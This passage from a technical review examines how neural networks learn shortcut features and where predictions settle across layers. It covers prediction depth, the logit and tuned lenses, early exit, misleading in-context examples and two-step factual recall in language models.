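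Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, used a two-class Colored MNIST in which 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 green. The network learned colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later. They argue that colour came first because networks first learn the features that explain the most variation in the data. The difference between the average red and green pictures explained 25.43% of the variation among the pictures, and the difference between the average low and high digits explained 16.61%.

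The gap between colour and digit is probably much larger than these figures suggest, because most low digits are red. Even if the digits' shapes made no difference to the average pictures, the two digit groups would still differ by 0.8 times as much as the two colours do, since each group is 90% one colour and 10% the other. That alone would explain 0.8² × 25.43%, or about 16.3%, which is nearly all of the digits' figure. This supports the idea that colour dominates the variation, but it also makes colour a poor test of whether learning time and depth can differ. A feature that shifts the average picture this much is easy to read from the pixels, so colour is both quick to learn and shallow.

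Li and colleagues also showed that batch size can change which feature a network favours. They trained networks on the same kind of data, computing each update from either all the pictures at once or batches of 128. Both methods reached 100% training accuracy. Li and colleagues then examined how each picture would change the network's weights. These changes still separated the pictures by colour after full-batch training, but they separated them by digit after small-batch training.

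### Four combinations of time and depth

A network can learn a feature early or late in training, and can compute it in few layers or many. The examples are uneven, and only one is a shortcut.

| Learned | Layers needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Few | Colour in Colored MNIST, which is readable from the pixels |
| Early | Many | The object class of each pixel, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
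| Late | Few | No measured example; a rare word or mark is a candidate |
| Late | Many | False labels in CIFAR-10, which the late layers memorise |

In the ResNet-50 example, Islam and colleagues trained new read-outs on the frozen network every five epochs. The read-out for each pixel's class scored 52.9 after ten of the 90 epochs and 60.0 at the end. An untrained network scored only about 6, so most of the improvement came in those ten epochs. Yet in the fully trained network, read-outs from each stage could barely identify a pixel's class before the fourth stage, so information learned early in training still appeared late in the network.

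Object outlines followed a similar pattern, with a score of 77.1 after ten epochs and 79.4 at the end, but an untrained network already scored about 58. Ten epochs is early in ImageNet training, but it covers roughly 13 million pictures, more than in 2,500 epochs of Waterbirds. The share of neurons related to shape also kept growing after the tenth epoch.

Gender on CelebA might be a shortcut of this kind. The hybrid experiments place most of its encoding in the later blocks but don't show when in training the network began to rely on it. Pretraining makes it plausible that this began early, because if a network already has deep features that respond to faces, its last layer can start using them after a few training steps, however many layers it takes to compute them.

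A rare cue is the best candidate for a feature learned late but computed in few layers. In a comparison of language models after one epoch with the finished versions, the models learned common features very early and rarer ones gradually. A rare word is as easy to read from the input as a common one, but the model has fewer chances to learn what the rare one predicts. Confirming that the model computes such a cue in few layers would require probing the layers.

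### Why the correlation can't settle a particular case

Even a strong correlation leaves many exceptions. If iteration learned and prediction depth had a correlation of 0.7 and both followed bell curves, about a quarter of the pictures in the earlier-learned half would be in the deeper half. The pictures that the network classifies using a shortcut could be among them, and a plot of averages would not show it.

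The correlation is also between scores for whole pictures, not for the individual features that matter to the question about shortcuts. A picture of a mallard on a lake has a water background, a beak and a body shape, and its prediction depth and iteration learned reflect whichever cues the network used. Both scores may follow the picture's overall difficulty. Kwok and colleagues found that most difficulty scores rise and fall together, so their agreement on ordinary pictures is little evidence about a single cue.

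A shortcut could be learned early without being computed in fewer layers. The time it takes to learn a feature depends partly on how often the feature appears with the label, while the number of layers depends on how much processing it needs. If a hospital inserts chest drains in most patients with collapsed lungs, a network may learn to use drains as a cue sooner, but a thin tube is no easier to distinguish from a rib.

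Baldock and colleagues note that examples that are relatively easy for a shallow network can be relatively hard for a deep one, and the reverse. They considered measuring a picture's difficulty by training networks of different depths and finding the smallest one that classifies it correctly, but rejected the method because it took too much computation. This measure could disagree with prediction depth, which shows only where one particular network settles its answer.

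### Separating time from depth

An experiment could plant two shortcuts in the same kind of picture, chosen so that networks learn them equally early but need different numbers of layers to compute them. One could be a slight colour tint, readable from the pixels. The other could be a pair of small shapes in opposite corners that match in one class and differ in the other, so that the network has to recognise both shapes and compare them. Training small networks of increasing depth on each cue alone would show how many layers each cue needs.

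The experimenters would then pair the tint with the label less often, until a full-sized network took as many training steps to adopt the tint as to adopt the matching shapes. They would record the step after which the network's answers on conflicting pictures follow each cue. If the answers based on the tint still settled in earlier layers, depth would depend on the processing a cue needs even when learning time is equal. The neighbour votes would again need a balanced set of stored pictures labelled with the network's own answers, because otherwise changing how often the tint goes with the label would also change the votes.

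The reverse experiment would keep one cue, such as the white patch, and change when the network learns it. The patch could appear on fewer training pictures, or only after several epochs. If prediction depth stayed the same, learning time would not determine where the network uses the patch. If depth increased, one explanation would be that the early layers had already stabilized, leaving later layers to learn the patch. Some networks might not learn to use a patch introduced after they have learned the core feature, so the comparison would have to include only networks that use it.

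Existing studies cover parts of this design. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues varied the number of layers and found that colour became readable early in training in every network, but colour and digit differ in both learning time and complexity. Li and colleagues changed which feature dominates by adjusting the batch size, so batch size might be another way to vary learning time without altering the images. The hybrid experiments show which blocks encode a shortcut, and repeating them with networks saved at different epochs would show when in training those blocks come to encode it.

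## Do language models settle easy predictions in early layers?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it runs all its layers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so each token has its own prediction depth. After "Today is a sunny", a model might settle on "day" halfway through its layers or only at the end. To find out, researchers need a way to read a prediction from a middle layer.

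### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, much as a ResNet block does. Let h_ℓ be the list that enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ what that layer adds. After the last layer, L, the model normalises the list and multiplies it by its unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score per token:

scores = Norm[h_ℓ + F_ℓ + … + F_L] W_U.

The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers would add:

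LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm[h_ℓ] W_U.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. In GPT-2, its predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. The method needs no training, but it assumes that an early layer stores information in the same form as the last one.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often just the token the model had last read, such as "sunny" again after "sunny". In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities differed from the final layer's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of a very small and a very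 large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects for the change of form between layers. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix A_ℓ and a list of constants b_ℓ that translate the activations before the unembedding matrix reads them:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The lens is trained to match the frozen model's final probabilities, not to predict the correct next token, so training doesn't reward it for finding information that the model never uses in its answers.

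The lens could still reach the model's answer by a different route. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the activations that most affected the lens, erased each one, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In a related test on Pythia 160M, the lens and the model responded to changes more similarly at later layers than at early ones, so the lens is the least reliable guide to the model in the early layers, where early settling would occur.

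### Prediction depth and learning time

Belrose and colleagues also repeated the comparison between prediction depth and iteration learned that Baldock and colleagues had made for pictures. They used Pythia 12B, whose developers saved 143 copies at regular intervals during training. They recorded each copy's answers to multiple-choice questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, to find when each answer stopped changing. They used a lens on the finished model to find each answer's prediction depth. The table shows the rank correlation between the two measures for six of the eleven tasks.

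| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
| RTE (the same question, other sentences) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

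With the tuned lens, predictions tended to settle in earlier layers for questions that the model answered consistently from early in training, but with many exceptions. The correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, with a median of 0.53. With the logit lens, it was negative on two tasks, so the choice of lens can reverse the result.

The model was only slightly better than chance on several of these tasks, including QNLI (53.0% accuracy with two possible answers) and MNLI (40.4% with three). On such tasks, both measures mostly reflect when a fairly arbitrary answer stopped changing. The correlations are more informative on PiQA and SciQ, where the model usually answered correctly.

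### Frequent words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the" or a comma, compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of these frequent first-layer predictions and almost all of the rare ones.

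These figures suggest that few answers are settled at the first layer. If 75% of the predictions are frequent tokens and a fifth of those match the final answer, the matches cover only about 15% of all positions. Some of them must be luck, since frequent tokens are often correct. A layer that always predicts "the" will seem to have settled every position where the final answer is "the", which is the same problem as with landbirds on Waterbirds.

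It is less clear whether the frequent tokens come from the model or from the lens. When a layer contains no useful information, a lens trained to match the model's final probabilities does best by giving their average, in which frequent tokens rank highest. To test for such a bias, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. They also point out that a bias in training should affect all layers, while frequent tokens dominate only the early ones. But a lens that falls back on averages would do so mainly in early layers, where it has the least information to use. The results show that early layers contain little information about the next token, but not that they actively promote common words.

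With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers were mostly rare, which would suggest the opposite. This is probably because nearly all of the vocabulary is rare and the lens doesn't decode those layers properly.

The words a model ends up predicting differ in how early they become its top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, both with 32 layers, determiners such as "the" and "a" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded the last layer at which each word moved to the top, which is much closer to prediction depth than the first appearance is.

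At layer 10, the top prediction matched the model's final prediction almost twice as often when the final prediction was a function word (such as a determiner or preposition) or punctuation as when it was a content word. Part of this difference arises because early layers tend to predict frequent tokens. Comparing words that are equally frequent but differ in how easy they are to predict from the sentence would show how much the sentence contributes.

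### Choosing among fixed answers

Language models seem to choose from a few options in two steps. Gupta and colleagues gave models four worked examples and then a multiple-choice question (answered A, B, C or D) or a film review (answered "positive" or "negative"). The valid options became the top-ranked predictions in roughly the first half of the layers, and their order changed in the later layers.

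They tested this without a lens by replacing the activations for a multiple-choice question at a chosen layer with those from a film review. When they did this in an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter. When they did it after the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative". So by that point the activations already determined which kind of answer the model would give.

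For the film reviews, "positive" was on average the leading option all the way to the last layer. This default complicates any measurement of depth on sentiment data. A "positive" answer would seem settled as soon as the default appeared, even if the model hadn't yet used anything in the review, and every "negative" answer would seem settled late.

### Do harder inputs get more layers?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no evidence that models use more depth on harder problems. The experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with school-level math word problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed them much less than skipping one in the first half, and hardly affected later tokens. But the second-half layers mattered just as much for the current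 token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers refine the next-token probabilities without building on one another's results.

To compare problems of different difficulty, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_ℓ:

d = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ.

In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. If all four layers mattered equally, it would be 2.5. A model that used its later layers more for hard problems would score higher on them. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. Each level of difficulty had only 20 examples, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

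Gupta and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since some predictions clearly emerged later than others. When a model recalled a fact whose answer was a single token, the right answer first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, compared with layer 5 for determiners. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token emerged in Pythia-6.9B at about layer 27, the second at 20, and the third, which is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text, at 12.

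Gupta and colleagues tracked the layer at which the prediction for the current token appears, while the depth score used each layer's effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues report that late layers have little such effect, so extra work there on a hard token would barely change the score. The two studies also involve different kinds of difficulty. A noun is harder to predict than "the", but a hard mathematics problem may need more written steps without needing more layers for any single token.

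The evidence that difficulty determines depth is also weaker than it first seems. In their main analysis, Gupta and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly. Among wrong answers, those with several tokens no longer needed more layers than those with one, although the later tokens still tended to appear in earlier layers than the first token.

Transformers don't have to use depth in a fixed way, so this pattern may come from how developers train these models. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics alone, and these used more layers for later steps of a calculation. A Llama model fine-tuned on the same kind of problem mostly didn't. The increase in layers was larger in a design that reuses the same layers repeatedly, and in models trained to predict only the answer rather than both the question and the answer. Csordás and colleagues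 suggest that learning to predict unpredictable questions takes up capacity that could be used to solve them.

They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models of different depths by training linear maps from each layer of the shallower model to each layer of the deeper one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. If so, a prediction that settles at layer 10 in one model may settle at layer 20 in a model twice as deep, even though it is no harder.

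*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions tuned to follow instructions and to reason at length. It found the same under-use of later layers across model sizes, types of training and task demands, but says the field needs better-validated measures of effective depth.

### Early exit from BERT to current models

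If predictions for easy tokens settle early, a model could stop early on them and save computation. According to *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022), DeeBERT applied BranchyNet's entropy rule to BERT. Early exit sometimes improves accuracy as well as speed, and the survey gives overthinking, which Kaya and colleagues had described in image classifiers, as a reason. The method in *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) instead stops when several classifiers in a row give the same answer. This rule is close to prediction depth, except that it stops without checking whether a later layer would change the answer.

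Those methods decide once per sentence when to stop, but *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), or CALM, decides for each token, so a model can stop early on an easy word and run every layer for the next. CALM applies early exit in T5, which has one stack of layers that reads the input and another that writes the output, and it does so in the second stack.

Early exit seems to have become less useful since then. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested open models with an idealised rule that could compare each layer with the final one before deciding whether to stop. For each model, they looked for the largest saving that lowered accuracy by no more than about 5 points. The table shows the results on 100 questions each from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

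| Model | MMLU accuracy, all layers | MMLU accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% | 24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Even the 4.69% for Llama2-7B is only one and a half of its 32 layers. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to better training and newer designs that leave fewer redundant layers. But GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, had the largest savings.

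Answers may settle earlier than these figures suggest. Wei and colleagues read the middle layers with the model's own output matrix, as the logit lens does, and that method works poorly before the end of the network. Their rule also looks for a layer that closely resembles the final one, but a layer can have the right top token while its other scores are still far from their final values. The table shows how little computation an unmodified model can save under this rule, and a tuned lens or a trained exit would probably save more.

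### False examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with wrong labels. In a sentiment task, for instance, every positive review would be labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They then asked about a new review and used the logit lens to decode an answer from each layer.

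In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. In later layers, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones. For GPT-J, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets. The table shows average accuracy over 14 tasks with incorrect examples, for the full models and for versions in which Halawi and colleagues switched off later layers.

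| Model | Layers kept | Full model | Later layers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the improvement is clear for GPT-J and negligible for GPT-NeoX. Halawi and colleagues report that an earlier layer outperformed the last one in all 11 of their models, and that the first 19 layers of Llama2-7B outperformed the whole model on all 14 datasets. When the examples were correct, switching off GPT-J's later layers lowered its score by only 1.5 points.

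Most of the harm came from attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens. Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off only those layers' other main component left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues identified heads that attend to the labels of similar examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five such heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern with the tuned lens in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens works poorly.

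Whether the late layers' answers are errors depends on how one interprets the prompt. If every example swaps the two labels, a reader could reasonably conclude that the task uses swapped labels. But late layers also lowered accuracy when the labels were random or only half correct, which left no consistent rule to follow.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues based a safeguard on this finding in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2026; first version 2025). Their model stops at the first layer whose most likely answer has a probability above a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model answers the question without the examples or documents in the prompt.

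Wynn and colleagues choose the threshold on a calibration set by comparing errors with and without the added context. A question scores +1 if the context turns a right answer wrong, −1 if it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise, and the average score must stay below a chosen limit. If the context makes 10 of 100 answers wrong and corrects 8, the average is 0.02, which passes a limit of 0.05. An earlier approach counted each −1 as 0, so the average would be 0.10 and the threshold would fail. Letting gains offset losses allowed the models to run 53% fewer layers than the earlier approach at that limit, averaged over eight classification tasks.

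The guarantee holds only on average, and only for questions like those in the calibration set. In a reading comprehension test, the model fell back on answering without the passage for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. This was more selective than chance, but the model still relied on the passage in 97% of the misleading cases.

Wynn and colleagues also forbade exits in the first half of the layers, because early layers often produced wrong answers with high confidence. The last layers were the most influenced by the false examples, so the best place to stop was in the middle.

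### Are the answers settled early the shortcut-based ones?

A function word prediction isn't a shortcut just because it settles early. A model that writes "the" after "in" is usually relying on a cue that also works in new text. The frequency-based predictions in the first layers are closer to shortcuts, because they depend on which words are common rather than on the sentence. But later layers replace most of them before the final answer.

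The closest evidence on real shortcuts comes from a task in which a model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Pairs that share many words usually do, so word overlap is a shortcut. *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a pair as consistent with the shortcut if more than 70% of the words overlap and the questions match, or if fewer than 30% overlap and they don't. Conflicting pairs have high overlap but don't match, or low overlap but do. In the paper's example from a related test set, a BERT model classified "'Captain' was broken up in 1762" and "'Captain' was rolled up in 1762" as a match because five of the six words are the same, although the meanings differ.

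Wang and colleagues attached a classifier to each layer of BERT. On consistent pairs, the classifiers on the first five layers did only slightly worse than those on higher layers. On conflicting pairs, all the classifiers did worse, and the first five did much worse than the rest. The overlap cue was therefore enough for the early layers' classifiers to answer consistent pairs correctly, but the information needed to answer correctly when the cue was misleading was mostly readable only in later layers.

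This result is consistent with early settling of shortcut-based answers but doesn't establish it. Wang and colleagues scored the classifiers against the correct label, not BERT's final answer, and reported averages over groups of pairs. The early classifiers may also use word overlap when BERT itself doesn't, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

One method for correcting the shortcut adds a chosen low layer's activations to the top layer's during training and removes them afterwards. The low layer has its own classifier, so it learns the overlap cue, and the top layer has to learn the rest. DeNetDM also adds two sets of activations together, but its deeper network learns the shortcut.

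*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tests a planted shortcut in film reviews, where the names of certain actors accompany positive or negative labels. It finds attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before the model has processed the whole review. This happens early in the text but not necessarily in an early layer, because a name near the start of a review can influence the answer in a late layer.

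No published study appears to have measured prediction depth on sentence-pair or sentiment data with a known shortcut. The tuned lens would suit such a test because it is trained to predict the model's own answer. As in the test suggested for Waterbirds, researchers would have to fit the lens on pairs in which the shortcut no longer predicts that answer. They would then take pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label and compare those the model classifies by overlap with those it gets right. Each comparison would have to be between pairs with the same final answer.

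## Do language models skip a step on two-step factual questions?

Two-step factual questions make it easier to compare shortcuts with longer computations, because you know in advance how many facts a model has to look up. Take the prompt "The capital of the country where Antoni Gaudí was born is". A model can work out that the country is Spain and then look up Spain's capital. Spain is the bridge entity, the middle item that the question doesn't name. A model can also go directly from the person to a city that often appears near their name in the training text. This shortcut gives the right answer for Francisco Goya, a Spanish painter who worked at the royal court in Madrid, but the wrong one for Gaudí, an architect whose name usually appears with Barcelona.

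The direct route could need fewer layers because it involves only one lookup. On the two-step route, the model can't look up the capital until some layer has produced a representation of Spain, so the second lookup must happen in a later layer. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this limit, because it writes "Spain" and then runs all its layers again for the next token, but a model that answers immediately must fit both lookups into one forward pass. This is a reason to expect the routes to differ in depth, but it doesn't show that they do, because both lookups might finish early, and a weak association between a person and a city might take many layers to outweigh the alternatives.

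### Old answers after an edit

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for direct associations between the starting item and the final answer in 3,000 questions that need two to four steps. They counted how often each pair appears in the same paragraph of Wikipedia, and more than two thirds of the pairs did so at least once. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times. For a question about the head of state of the musician Jerry Rivers's country, "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never appeared together.

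These counts show only that a model could have learned a direct association. To test whether models rely on such associations, Ju and colleagues used knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual question. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that the next Olympic Games are in Asia, and an edit changes the host country from Japan to France. The model should now answer "Europe" if it works out the continent from the country, but it will still answer "Asia" if it uses the direct association.

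Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three methods and asked each multi-step question in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when the model answered all the single-step questions correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to the full question. Depending on the model and the method, 15% to 24% of the edited questions had a shortcut failure in at least one wording, and 9% to 23% had a correct answer in at least one. For the questions that failed in all three wordings, the starting item and the old answer tended to appear together more often in Wikipedia.

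An old answer can also come from the two-step route. One of the editing methods changes the weights of a single layer, so a model that looks up the edited fact in a later layer might still find the old version there. But this wouldn't explain the link with Wikipedia counts, so direct associations probably cause at least some of the failures.

Ju and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts by zeroing the neurons that mattered most to the multi-step answers, on questions whose starting item and answer appear together more than ten times. In LLaMA-2, shortcut failures fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the share of questions answered correctly changed by only −1 to +3 points. Removing the old answer rarely produced the new one, which suggests that the two-step route often wasn't working well enough to produce it.

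### Evidence for a middle step

In the same month, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for evidence that models take both steps. They built 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested three LLaMA-2 models. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They didn't remove questions that a model could answer through a shortcut.

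The researchers tested the first lookup by using the logit lens to read the probability of "Stevie" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and at the end of a phrase that points to someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". If the model weren't resolving the phrase, the probability would be higher for the matching phrase only half the time. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

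To test the second lookup, they changed the activations slightly in the direction that made "Stevie" more likely and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so for at most 61% to 65% of prompts, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This is weaker evidence of a connected two-step route than it seems, because both tests would succeed on about 45% of prompts (0.71 × 0.64) even if their outcomes were unrelated. The comparison is approximate because the two peak success rates come from neighbouring layers, but it suggests that a prompt that passed one test was hardly more likely to pass the other.

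The results varied greatly with the type of question. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the first test succeeded for 92% to 100% of prompts and the second for 82% to 89%. The second test also succeeded for 81% to 86% of prompts about the founder of someone's university. In the largest model, both tests succeeded for more than 64% of prompts in 12 of the 52 question types, while many other types showed little sign of a two-step route.

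Yang and colleagues measured whether the two-step route has any influence on the answer, not whether it produces the answer. They point out that a model may combine several routes, including simple associations between words that occur together. A prompt could pass both tests even if the direct route mostly determined the answer.

### Filtering out the direct route

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove questions that models could answer by shortcut before looking inside the models. They started with 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and gave each model two shortened versions of each. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably naming someone famous. "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the relation between the song and its performer, so a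 correct answer suggests a direct association between the song and Ono. They dropped any question that a model answered correctly from either version, which removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

The filter can remove answers that the model reached in two steps, because a model might read "The spouse of Imagine" and work out John Lennon anyway. The filter also keeps shortcuts that need the whole question, such as a sentence the model has memorised. The 10% to 14% is a share of all the questions, including many that the model can't answer, so the share among correct answers is probably higher.

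Models can still combine facts in one forward pass on questions chosen to exclude shortcuts, though much less reliably than when they write out the steps. The bridge entity can also be read from their activations more often on the types of question they handle well. Fine-tuning a model on invented facts rules out shortcuts more strictly, because the names have never appeared together. Models fail to combine two facts learned this way but can combine an invented fact with a real one.

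### When the second lookup comes too late

Biran and colleagues interpreted the models' activations with a method called Patchscopes. They took the activations for one token at one layer and inserted them in place of a placeholder "x" in another prompt. That prompt contains short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", which lead the model to describe "x" in the same way. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the activations as encoding him.

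The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity was first decoded from the last token of "the performer of Imagine", and the average layer at which the answer was first decoded from the last token of the whole prompt. Of the questions the model got wrong, the table includes only those where it answered both single-step questions correctly.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, model right | Bridge entity, model wrong | Answer, model right | Answer, model wrong |
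|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model. In four of the six, it appeared later when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly, though by only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second lookup can come too late. If the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12, only later layers can look up his wife, and the knowledge needed may be available only in earlier ones. The direct route would avoid this problem because it needs only one lookup.

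The test that identified these layers was generous, because Biran and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the second prompt and let the model write three continuations each time. A description of "Imagine" is also likely to mention Lennon whatever the original question asked. Depending on how strictly Biran and colleagues matched the text, the early-layer results may show only that the model knows who wrote the song, not that it has started to answer the question.

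The layer at which Patchscopes first decodes the answer also differs from the prediction depth. When LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, Patchscopes first decoded the answer at layer 16.2 on average. But when Biran and colleagues looked at what each layer adds to the activations, the word the model went on to produce became the most strongly promoted word only at about layer 25.

The order of the two lookups is also less clear at the last token of the prompt. In three of the four Llama models, Patchscopes first decoded the bridge entity there slightly later, on average, than the answer. The averages come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that the model found the answer first on any one question. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) similarly reports that items from later steps were often easier to decode at the last token than items from earlier steps, even in shallow layers.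 It argues that the words in the prompt can make a later item likely before the model has explicitly found the ones in between. If so, the layer where an answer first appears doesn't by itself show whether the model took a shortcut or did the two lookups in sequence.

To test whether the second lookup comes too late, Biran and colleagues ran each prompt, recorded one token's activations at a later layer, and ran the prompt again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, lets the model use its early layers a second time. It corrected 32% to 66% of the models' wrong answers.

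That range is an upper estimate, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some corrections could be luck. Kaya and colleagues' count of pictures that any one of seven classifiers got right could also be partly luck. Checking how often some pair of layers produces a specific wrong answer, such as the spouse of a different singer, would show how much luck contributes. Biran and colleagues note that back-patching isn't practical yet, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

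The failures may have other explanations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that found higher layers often don't use the bridge entity, even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

### Both routes in one answer

A model can use both the two-step route and the shortcut on the same question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a replacement model in which 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning, stand in for the original neurons. They drew a graph of how strongly the features affected one another and the answer, "Austin".

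In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital. Together these lead to "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to the features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps on this prompt and also uses a shortcut.

The researchers checked the graph by changing the original model's activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The direct connection from Dallas wasn't strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin", so the two-step route mattered more here.

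The result comes from one carefully chosen prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a broader check on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. An automated method found features for the bridge entity in 97 of the graphs, and human reviewers found them in two more. The two-step route therefore seems common for capitals, though finding bridge features doesn't show how much a direct route also contributed.

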